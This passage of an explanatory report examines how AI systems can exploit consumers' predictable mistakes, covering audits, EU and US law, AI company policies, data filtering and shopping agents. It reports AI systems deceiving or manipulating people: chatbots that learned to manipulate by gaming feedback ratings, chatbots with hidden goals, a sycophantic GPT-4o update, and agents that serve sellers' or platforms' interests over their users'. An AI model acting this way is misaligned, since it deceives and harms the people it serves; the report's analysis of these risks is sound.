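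The message could also change people's preferences, for example by making them feel foolish for using the service so little. Trying several neutral wordings would show how much the wording affects the result. For investments, the auditor should ask before the outcome is known, because people may judge a purchase by whether it made money rather than by whether it was sensible at the time.

### Useful personalisation

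A system can use personal information without exploiting anyone. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini told a customer who was short of money not to pay for seat selection, even though it had been instructed to sell it. An exploitative reply could have used the same detail to make the sale.

An auditor can't tell from sales figures alone whether a system is exploiting customers' biases or serving their preferences. For example, a shop might show everyone the same product, then try two systems that choose a product for each customer. The auditor could later show buyers the alternatives and ask whether they would make the same choice again.

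| For every 1,000 customers | Buy | Would choose it again | Would choose differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same product for everyone | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Useful personalisation | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Exploitation | 120 | 60 | 60 |

Both systems raise sales by half. With the useful one, 38 more people get something they still want after comparing it with the alternatives. With the exploitative one, 10 fewer do, and the number of mistakes rises sixfold. A real system may help most customers and exploit a few, so the auditor should also compare the figures for people with different predicted weaknesses.

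The information in this test must be accurate and come from someone other than the seller. Yang, Kagawa and Baba warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026) that explanations tailored to a person's own criteria can steer decisions, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. A buyer who still believes such an explanation would endorse the mistake.

### A score that identifies victims

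George and colleagues suggest using people's fixed points to find those at risk before manipulation begins. A seller could use the same score to choose targets and skip the 36% who resist. Kran and colleagues similarly warn that someone could use their benchmark to train a model to be more manipulative.

An auditor can reduce the danger by reporting results only for groups and deleting individual scores. This would stop the audit from leaking a list of easy targets, but a platform could still make its own, because it already has the records of people's choices that the method needs.

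## What do laws and company rules forbid?

Most of the relevant laws forbid certain methods or certain kinds of harm, and few forbid a company to profit from mistakes it predicts its customers will make. An auditor who proves that a company picks out forgetful customers therefore hasn't yet shown that it broke any law.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct ban. Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids them to exploit certain vulnerabilities. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

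Both bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states at a consultation saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had little practical experience with it.

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains how it interprets each part of the ban. Courts don't have to follow them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

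Article 5(1)(a) applies only to AI systems, a category that generally excludes fixed rules such as "send an alert when a price moves by 5%". It also covers only systems that use one of three kinds of technique. A subliminal technique works without the person noticing, like an image that flashes past too quickly to see. A purposefully manipulative technique is meant to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

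Manipulation can be forbidden even if nobody intends it. The European Commission expressly includes systems that learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The technique must also aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect. It must appreciably reduce their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group. EU consumer law describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant, but in a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. When a system tailors its manipulation to one person, authorities can consider the effect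 on that person instead.

Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity and duration matter, as do the number of people affected and their vulnerability.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites one of the Commission's examples, an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. Loneliness, overconfidence and forgetfulness aren't on the list. A company that exploits them could still break Article 5(1)(a), but only if it also uses one of the three kinds of technique.

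### Three cases under the ban

If a companion chatbot responds to a goodbye by saying it exists only for the user, that probably counts as a manipulative technique, because the message is designed to make the user feel guilty about leaving. But in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this message kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, which is neither a substantial distortion of behaviour nor a significant harm.

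Repetition could change whether the EU AI Act prohibits a practice. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with risks that include suicidal behaviour. An authority would therefore need evidence about months of use. If the app exploited children's immaturity, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply.

In the second case, the shop charges the rushed parent $25 instead of $15 for a thermometer. If it states the price honestly, it hasn't clearly used a forbidden technique, and being in a hurry isn't a listed vulnerability. The parent would also have bought the thermometer anyway. The shop would be in a weaker position if it steered the parent from a $15 thermometer to a $25 one, because the guidelines include misdirection among the forbidden techniques, meaning drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest.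 Even then, the parent would lose only $10.

The third case is a broker whose AI system picks customers who have just lost money and prompts them to buy same-day options. Significant harm is easier to show here because some of them could lose most of their savings, but a forbidden technique is harder to show because the prompt may be accurate. The best evidence would be records showing that the system chose these customers because they tend to chase their losses, and that the broker knew how such customers usually fared. The broker could reply that the customers wanted a risky product and that it had followed financial rules. The Commission often treats such compliance as a sign that a practice isn't manipulative.

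| Case | Forbidden technique or listed vulnerability | Distorted decision | Significant harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One guilt-laden farewell | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Higher price for a rushed parent | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Prompt to buy options after a loss | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the likely losses are large |

The ban is narrow on purpose. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret it narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

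### Deceptive interfaces and the Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary EU consumer law requires less proof. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from misleading or unduly pressuring consumers, whether or not they use AI. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, but it doesn't have to prove significant harm.

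The Digital Services Act adds a ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. A shop that sells only its own goods is not normally such a platform, and neither is a broker's app. The ban would therefore probably not help the parent or the options trader.

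On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would also add rules on dark patterns, unfair personalisation and addictive design. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after becoming law.

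The proposed ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces would cover every trader that has an interface. The Commission could add designs to a list of those forbidden in all circumstances, without new legislation. It could also fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases it investigated itself.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power to update the list but want it to cover offline practices too. They also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects. This would help in the chatbot case, since the chatbot's guilt trip is meant to influence that decision.

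The proposal is weaker on prices. It would ban personalised pricing based on profiling only where the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a child or vulnerable. A misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement could make them vulnerable, so the parent of a very sick baby might qualify. But traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so a shop that sorted customers only by expected profit could plausibly say it didn't know.

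According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed article on advertising omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, although the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included one. The article covers only children and the use of sensitive data, such as health records.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, though neither legal test refers to AI or biases. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh.

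The FTC used these powers against Amazon in 2023, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic poem. The FTC also relied on a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose the terms of automatic renewals, obtain consent and provide a simple way to cancel. A judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

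In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people. It admitted no wrongdoing, but had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easy. The company with the free trial could meet both requirements and still profit from customers who forget to cancel.

States have begun to regulate personalised prices. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The rushed parent would learn from the notice that the shop had used their data, but not whether the price was higher than usual or what other people were paying.

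Maryland went further in 2026 with a law that restricts large food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular shopper more. A California law that took effect in January 2026 instead targets competitors that coordinate through shared pricing software. Such coordination can raise everyone's prices without exploiting any bias.

### When many people lose a little

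The free trial costs 30,000 people $40 each, or $1.2 million in total. Whether this counts as significant harm under the AI Act depends on whether a court would consider each person's loss separately or the total.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each individual should always be "material and significant". A passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes harms that accumulate over time. Together, these suggest that small losses can add up to significant harm when one person bears them all, but probably not when each falls on a different person. A chatbot that persuaded a lonely user to spend €5 a day would cost that person €1,825 a year, which could be significant for someone on a low income, whereas a single $40 loss from a forgotten trial probably wouldn't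 be.

The AI Act's threshold leaves a gap, because a company can use prediction to take a little from each of many people. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they test for effects well below that threshold.

American law handles the problem better. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said an injury can be substantial if it does a small amount of harm to many people. The Amazon refunds average about $43 per person, close to the loss from the free trial. The FTC would still have to show that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the charge, which would be difficult if the company had stated the terms clearly and made cancelling easy.

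EU consumer law can also take small losses into account. The Commission estimates that its new proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That is roughly €30 per person for a population of about 450 million.

### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive systems

In the United States, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but a notification or a list of popular stocks may not count as a recommendation. In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule to close this gap. It would have covered almost any technology that brokers or investment advisers used, when interacting with investors, to predict or guide their behaviour, and it would not have required proof of harm.

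A firm would have had to examine each such technology, and test it before use and periodically afterwards, to find out whether it took the firm's own interests into account. If it did, the firm would have had to decide whether this put its interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough. Firms would also have needed written procedures, annual reviews and detailed records.

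Suppose a broker's system can send a customer a prompt about shares or one about options, and the customer is equally likely to act on either. By Ernst and Spatt's figures, the broker earns about ten times as much if the customer spends the money on options rather than shares, so a system that maximises revenue will always send the options prompt. Under the proposal, the broker could have removed revenue from the system's goal or adjusted the system until revenue no longer affected which prompt it sent. Switching the goal to the number of trades would not have solved the problem, because the broker earns money from trades too.

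Critics objected most strongly to the proposal's breadth. Industry groups and Hester Peirce, one of two commissioners who voted against it, argued that the definition could cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. A firm might have had to document and test a simple retirement calculator. Some firms might have dropped useful features, such as reminders to save, to avoid the cost. Critics also argued that existing rules dealt with conflicts of interest, and that the SEC was abandoning its long reliance on disclosure without good reason.

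The first objection is strong, but the SEC could have met it by narrowing the definition to systems that learn from customers' behaviour and choose what to show them. The argument for disclosure is weaker, because a customer who responds to a prompt within seconds is unlikely to read a document about the broker's incentives. Even a customer who knew about a conflict wouldn't know from that which prompts it had affected.

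The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of leadership, without having to settle these arguments. It also withdrew its proposals on order auctions and best execution. Brokers therefore never had to run the tests, and nobody knows how many systems would have failed them.

### What AI companies forbid

Of the three leading AI companies discussed here, only Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation in its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework. Under the threshold, added in September 2025, a model qualifies if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model widely, the company would have to make the case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The published definition doesn't put a number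 on "severe", so outsiders can't tell how close the effects that Akbulut and colleagues measured are to that level.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track. The company dropped it in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through its rules for product use and model behavior. The rules for model behavior forbid manipulating users or pursuing a hidden agenda. After a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. That trigger is vaguer than Google DeepMind's but could block a launch over much less dramatic harm.

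Anthropic's main rules on manipulation are in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not use it against their customers, for example by having it create false urgency. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on other dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

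All three companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

A model's training can protect a business's customers. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the option it was told to sell. But a developer's policy has no effect on a bookmaker that trains its own model on betting records. Nor does it help when a company uses a chatbot that follows the policy to send a polite, accurate offer to people the company expects to make a mistake.

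### Bans, disclosure or loyalty?

Bans work best against practices that an inspector can recognise, such as a false countdown clock or a hidden cancel button. A company can check its product against a list of banned designs, and an authority can enforce the list without measuring anyone's reasoning. But companies can invent new designs faster than legislators can ban them, so there is good reason to let regulators update the list. Even an updated list won't catch a company whose product looks the same to everyone and that uses a model only to select who receives an offer.

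Disclosure costs less and leaves people free to choose. It helps when they can act on the information, for instance by comparing two brokers' prices. It does little for someone who is about to forget something. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the Digital Fairness Act for leaving users to do too much of the work to protect themselves. Disclosure can also fail as Gabaix and Laibson describe, when informed customers learn to avoid a charge and the company keeps collecting it from the rest.

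A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using what it knows about people against their interests. Lawyers and doctors already owe their clients and patients such a duty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should owe a similar one, because people have to trust them with personal data and can't see how the companies use it. Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of companies exploiting mistakes they can predict, since it covers how a company uses its knowledge and not just how it designs its messages.

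*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) argues that a vague duty of loyalty to users might change little while making regulators less willing to impose stricter rules. A doctor can earn a living without making patients sicker, but some online companies depend on getting users to do things that aren't good for them. Their directors also owe duties to shareholders.

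Experience with brokers suggests that the scope of the duty matters as much as its strength, because a company can avoid a duty that applies only to advice if it steers people without advising them. In 2020, Massachusetts began to require brokers that give investment advice to put their customers' interests first. Robinhood challenged the rule, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2023. But Robinhood also maintained that it didn't make recommendations, and the settlement of the state's case against it didn't resolve whether it did.

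A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. It could bar companies from selecting customers because they are likely to make a costly mistake, while allowing them to use the same prediction to help those customers. An auditor could check for this by comparing the selected customers with a random group. The company with the free trial could send reminders to the people it expected to forget, but it couldn't aim the offer at them. It would probably stop offering the trial, which loses money without targeting. Forgetful customers would no longer pay for something they didn't want, but those who would have cancelled in time would lose a free trial.

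## Can product design or a person's own AI give protection?

A ban on targeting forgetful customers does little until someone enforces it. Developers could also build products that are less profitable when people make mistakes, and customers could use their own AI to avoid those mistakes.

### Changing what the system maximises

In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, changing only the AI adversary's goal made it share money more evenly instead of keeping as much as it could. How a system uses its knowledge of people therefore depends on what its developers reward.

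Suppose an online shop's system can choose between two page layouts, and the shop surveys buyers afterwards to find out which purchases they regret.

| For every 1,000 visitors | Sales | Regretted | Not regretted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout A | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Layout B | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A system that maximises sales picks layout A. If the shop deducts k points for each regretted sale, A scores 120 − 60k and B scores 100 − 10k, so the system switches to B once k is above 0.4. The shop then makes 20 fewer sales, but 30 more people buy something they are happy with.

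Regret is harder to measure than sales. A system rewarded for good survey answers may learn to influence those answers, as the chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues did with ratings. People's stated wishes can also be partisan, as Milli and colleagues found when they re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted.

The shop also has little reason to give up 20 sales. Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that most controversies about AI are really about who chooses its objective, and that in practice whoever controls the data and other inputs makes that choice. Easy returns could change the shop's incentives. If a return cancels the profit on a sale, layout B becomes more profitable once more than 40% of people who regret a purchase send it back.

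### Delays and spending limits

A delay gives people time to reconsider. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a pause that lowered the chance of impulsively starting another video from 0.80 to 0.50 would cut a visit from nine videos to six and raise the viewer's net benefit from 6 to 9. Someone who really wanted the next video would lose only a few seconds.

Experiments are needed to test whether a pause weakens impulses that much. Einav and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence, since many subscribers cancelled when they had to enter a new card's details. But that interruption required them to decide whether to keep subscribing. A delay alone wouldn't help someone who has forgotten about a free trial.

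Delays can also block sensible choices. A one-day wait before buying options would stop some people from acting on a headline, but it would also stop a shareholder from using a same-day option for protection on the day of an earnings report. A broker could reduce this problem by imposing the wait only on customers who try to raise their stakes soon after a loss.

A spending limit caps the damage from a mistake rather than preventing the mistake. For example, a gambler can set a deposit limit of $100 a month while calm, and the betting site will then refuse anything above it late at night. Raising the limit has to take a day or more, or the gambler can undo it on impulse. A limit has little downside when customers choose their own. A single limit for everyone is cruder, because $100 may be a serious loss for one customer and trivial for another. Either kind protects people less if they can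 open an account with another bookmaker.

### Keeping psychology out of the training data

In the November 2025 article *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Martin Skladany proposes a ban on training AI models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, including findings on anchoring, loss aversion and the framing of choices. He calls such restrictions "datarails" and argues that removing text before training is easier than anticipating every trick that might get a model to misuse it afterwards. Companies would have to document what they removed and let inspectors see random samples of their data. Governments could also pay hackers to check finished models for knowledge of the banned research.

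Experiments in other subjects show that filtering training data can keep knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a second program that checked the flagged documents. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject but performed as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They were also resistant to further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

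In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens from the training data, which damaged knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

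The ability to manipulate people may be harder to remove from a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering might therefore remove the results of an experiment on loss aversion, but a model can still learn from novels, advertisements and family arguments how to make people feel guilty. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt. A seller could get round Skladany's ban in the same way, by pasting a summary of behavioural economics into a chatbot's instructions.

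The ban would also miss systems that learn from records of people's choices rather than psychology papers, such as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary and the free trial company's behaviour model. Skladany accepts that AI might discover human weaknesses on its own, but says this is no reason to give it the research. That is a fair argument for filtering chatbots' training data, but it doesn't address the systems that learn from choices, which provide some of the clearest experimental evidence of AI steering people.

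The main drawback is that a model trained without texts about a bias may be less able to warn people about it. Skladany would consider exceptions for medical research and for specialised educational tools that are closed off from other systems. A general chatbot that people ask for shopping advice would probably not qualify.

### When AI advice helps and when it misleads

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research and consulting organisation, tested such advice in August 2025 on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. The first had no AI, and the second could choose to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to message the assistant before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but their assistant asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

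Everyone faced imaginary decisions designed to reveal four biases. In one, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. They should have ignored the money already spent, but those who had paid $300 were more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid $30.

| Bias | What BIT varied | Effect without AI | Effect with required AI advice |
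| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | Whether people had already paid $30 or $300 for the hotel | 29 points more kept the hotel | 16 points more |
| Outcome bias | Whether the more reliable of two taxi routes had just caused a delay | 32 points more chose the less reliable route | 10 points more |
| Anchoring | Whether people saw the number 100 or 50,000 before estimating daily US births | Median estimate rose by 24,000 | Rose by 2,000 |
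| Decoy | Whether a magazine also offered a clearly inferior subscription | 10 points fewer chose the cheapest option | 30 points fewer |

The assistant reduced the first three biases, though it may have reduced anchoring just by supplying the answer. About 9,900 babies are born in the US each day, and BIT's detailed estimates put the median answer with AI between about 8,800 and 9,700, whichever number people had seen first. Those estimates imply the anchor moved answers by about 800, even less than the 2,000 in the table. An assistant might offer less protection to someone haggling over a used car whose value it can't look up.

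The assistant made matters worse when there was a decoy. The magazine cost $59 online, $125 in print, or $125 for both, so nobody should have wanted print alone. When BIT's staff tried the assistant, it could identify the print-only offer as a decoy that pushes people towards the $125 bundle, but still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. When there was no decoy, it sometimes mistook the bundle's price for an anchor and steered people towards the cheaper option.

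The assistant that encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases, although people in that group took almost four minutes longer to finish than those without AI. The assistant did lead to more consistent answers to a pair of moral dilemmas. Slowing people down may therefore achieve little unless they also get useful information.

When BIT took the AI away and gave everyone new decisions involving sunk costs and decoys, the groups no longer differed significantly. Dropout rates also varied widely. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished, compared with 70% in the group that had to consult the ordinary assistant. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this uneven dropout could have greatly exaggerated some of the effects or even reversed them.

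### Agents that accept the default

A person can ignore an assistant's bad advice, but an AI agent that shops for someone may complete the purchase itself. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game. Players choose a basket of prizes whose values are hidden, and can give up points to reveal some of the values first.

In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time.

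In other rounds, the game suggested a basket at random. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and at least eight models took it significantly more often. When it came after a provisional choice, people took it 25% of the time. Many models took it 42% to 77% of the time, but o3 Mini took it only 7% of the time. The timing is unrelated to a basket's value, so a seller could sway some agents just by changing when it makes a suggestion.

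The game could also draw attention to one row of prizes by making it cheaper to inspect. Even when another row would have been more informative, people looked at the cheaper row first 57% of the time, and six models did so more than 90% of the time.

Accepting the default was often a good decision. With defaults, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. But Cherep and colleagues chose the default using a rule that tended to favour good baskets. A shop would choose a default that increased its profit, and an agent that always accepted it would cost its user money. Anyone who judged the models only by their scores would have missed this weakness.

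The strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem before acting, did better. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed all these cues about as often as people did. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time when set to minimal reasoning. With medium reasoning, it did so less often than people but cost over 100 times as much to run. Even low reasoning cost almost 30 times as much as minimal.

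If a decision costs a tenth of a cent with minimal reasoning, it would cost about 3 cents with low reasoning and 10 cents with medium. Either price is well worth paying for someone choosing a $300 flight. But a company that provides a free agent to millions of people would save a lot of money by using less reasoning, and its users probably wouldn't notice.

Models much stronger than GPT-5 have since appeared, and they may resist these cues with less computation. The game is also far simpler than a real shop. Matching people is a low standard, since people accepted the default 88% of the time.

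### Who controls the agent, and who pays for it?

In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to help consumers search, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. He describes a New York Times subscriber who found that he could cancel only by phone, put off calling, and stopped paying only when someone stole his credit card. Page also cites a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second. An AI agent could make the call or read the agreement with little effort from its user.

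Such agents might protect people who don't use them. Of the people the free trial company targets, 30% forget to cancel, and the company breaks even if 7.5% do. If three quarters of those who forget had an agent that cancelled for them, the company would make no profit, and if more did, it would stop making the offer. But it could learn to recognise customers with agents and target the rest.

In *AI will rip off consumers unless they fight back*, O'Neil (2026) expects sellers to use AI and personal data to work out the most each buyer will pay. O'Neil, a data scientist who runs an algorithmic auditing company, searched Amazon for a beanbag chair at the same time as a friend. The first results showed roughly the same product, at $188 for O'Neil and $88 for the friend. One comparison can't show why the results differed, but an independent agent working for the buyer might have found the $88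 chair by reading past the first page.

O'Neil and Page could both be right, because O'Neil is writing about AI that sellers own and pay for, whereas Page's hopes depend on agents that act for the buyer. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, from October 2026, challenges Page more directly. It calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access, with less responsibility. The warning assumes that whoever runs the agent can profit from what it learns about its user.

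*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside its user's. How an agent earns money affects which mistakes its operator can profit from.

| Who runs the agent | Who pays | How the operator could profit from a user's mistake |
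| --- | --- | --- |
| A shop | The shop | The agent recommends a more expensive product |
| An AI company | Sellers, through commissions or advertising | The agent favours the seller that pays most |
| An AI company | The user, through a subscription | The user forgets to cancel the agent |

Walmart's agent, Sparky, belongs in the first row. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that such agents also collect the data that surveillance pricing needs.

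For the second row, Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks how someone buying an airline ticket could know whether their agent had found the best deal or taken a commission. Suppose one flight costs $300 and pays no commission, while an equally good one costs $330 and pays the agent $20. A free agent that recommends the second flight earns $20 and costs its user an extra $30. A rival that charges $2, takes no commission and recommends the first flight would save the user $28, but the free agent looks cheaper, as does the hotel that hides its charges for extras.

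In *Building Consumer Agency*, Consumer Reports predicts that nobody will trust an agent that doesn't have their best interests at heart. Sabour and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because most people found the chatbots with a hidden goal helpful. Users would need independent tests to find out which agents are loyal. A tester could give several agents the same shopping list and compare what they buy and the commissions they earn.

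Even an agent that is loyal to its user needs access to online shops. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, the results will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. Amazon also has its own assistant, Rufus. A shop may have good reasons to block automated visitors, such as security, but doing so also makes it harder for customers to compare prices.

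The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says agents could help people compare tariffs and switch providers, but warns that they could also steer users in ways the users don't fully understand, according to the law firm Cripps. It wants people to be able to move their data between services so that no single agent locks them in. According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), it also wants each agent to have clear limits and users to have an effective way to override the agent. For example, a user could let an agent compare prices and cancel subscriptions but require it to ask before buying anything. This would be less convenient, but an agent that accepted a shop's default option couldn't spend the user's money without approval.
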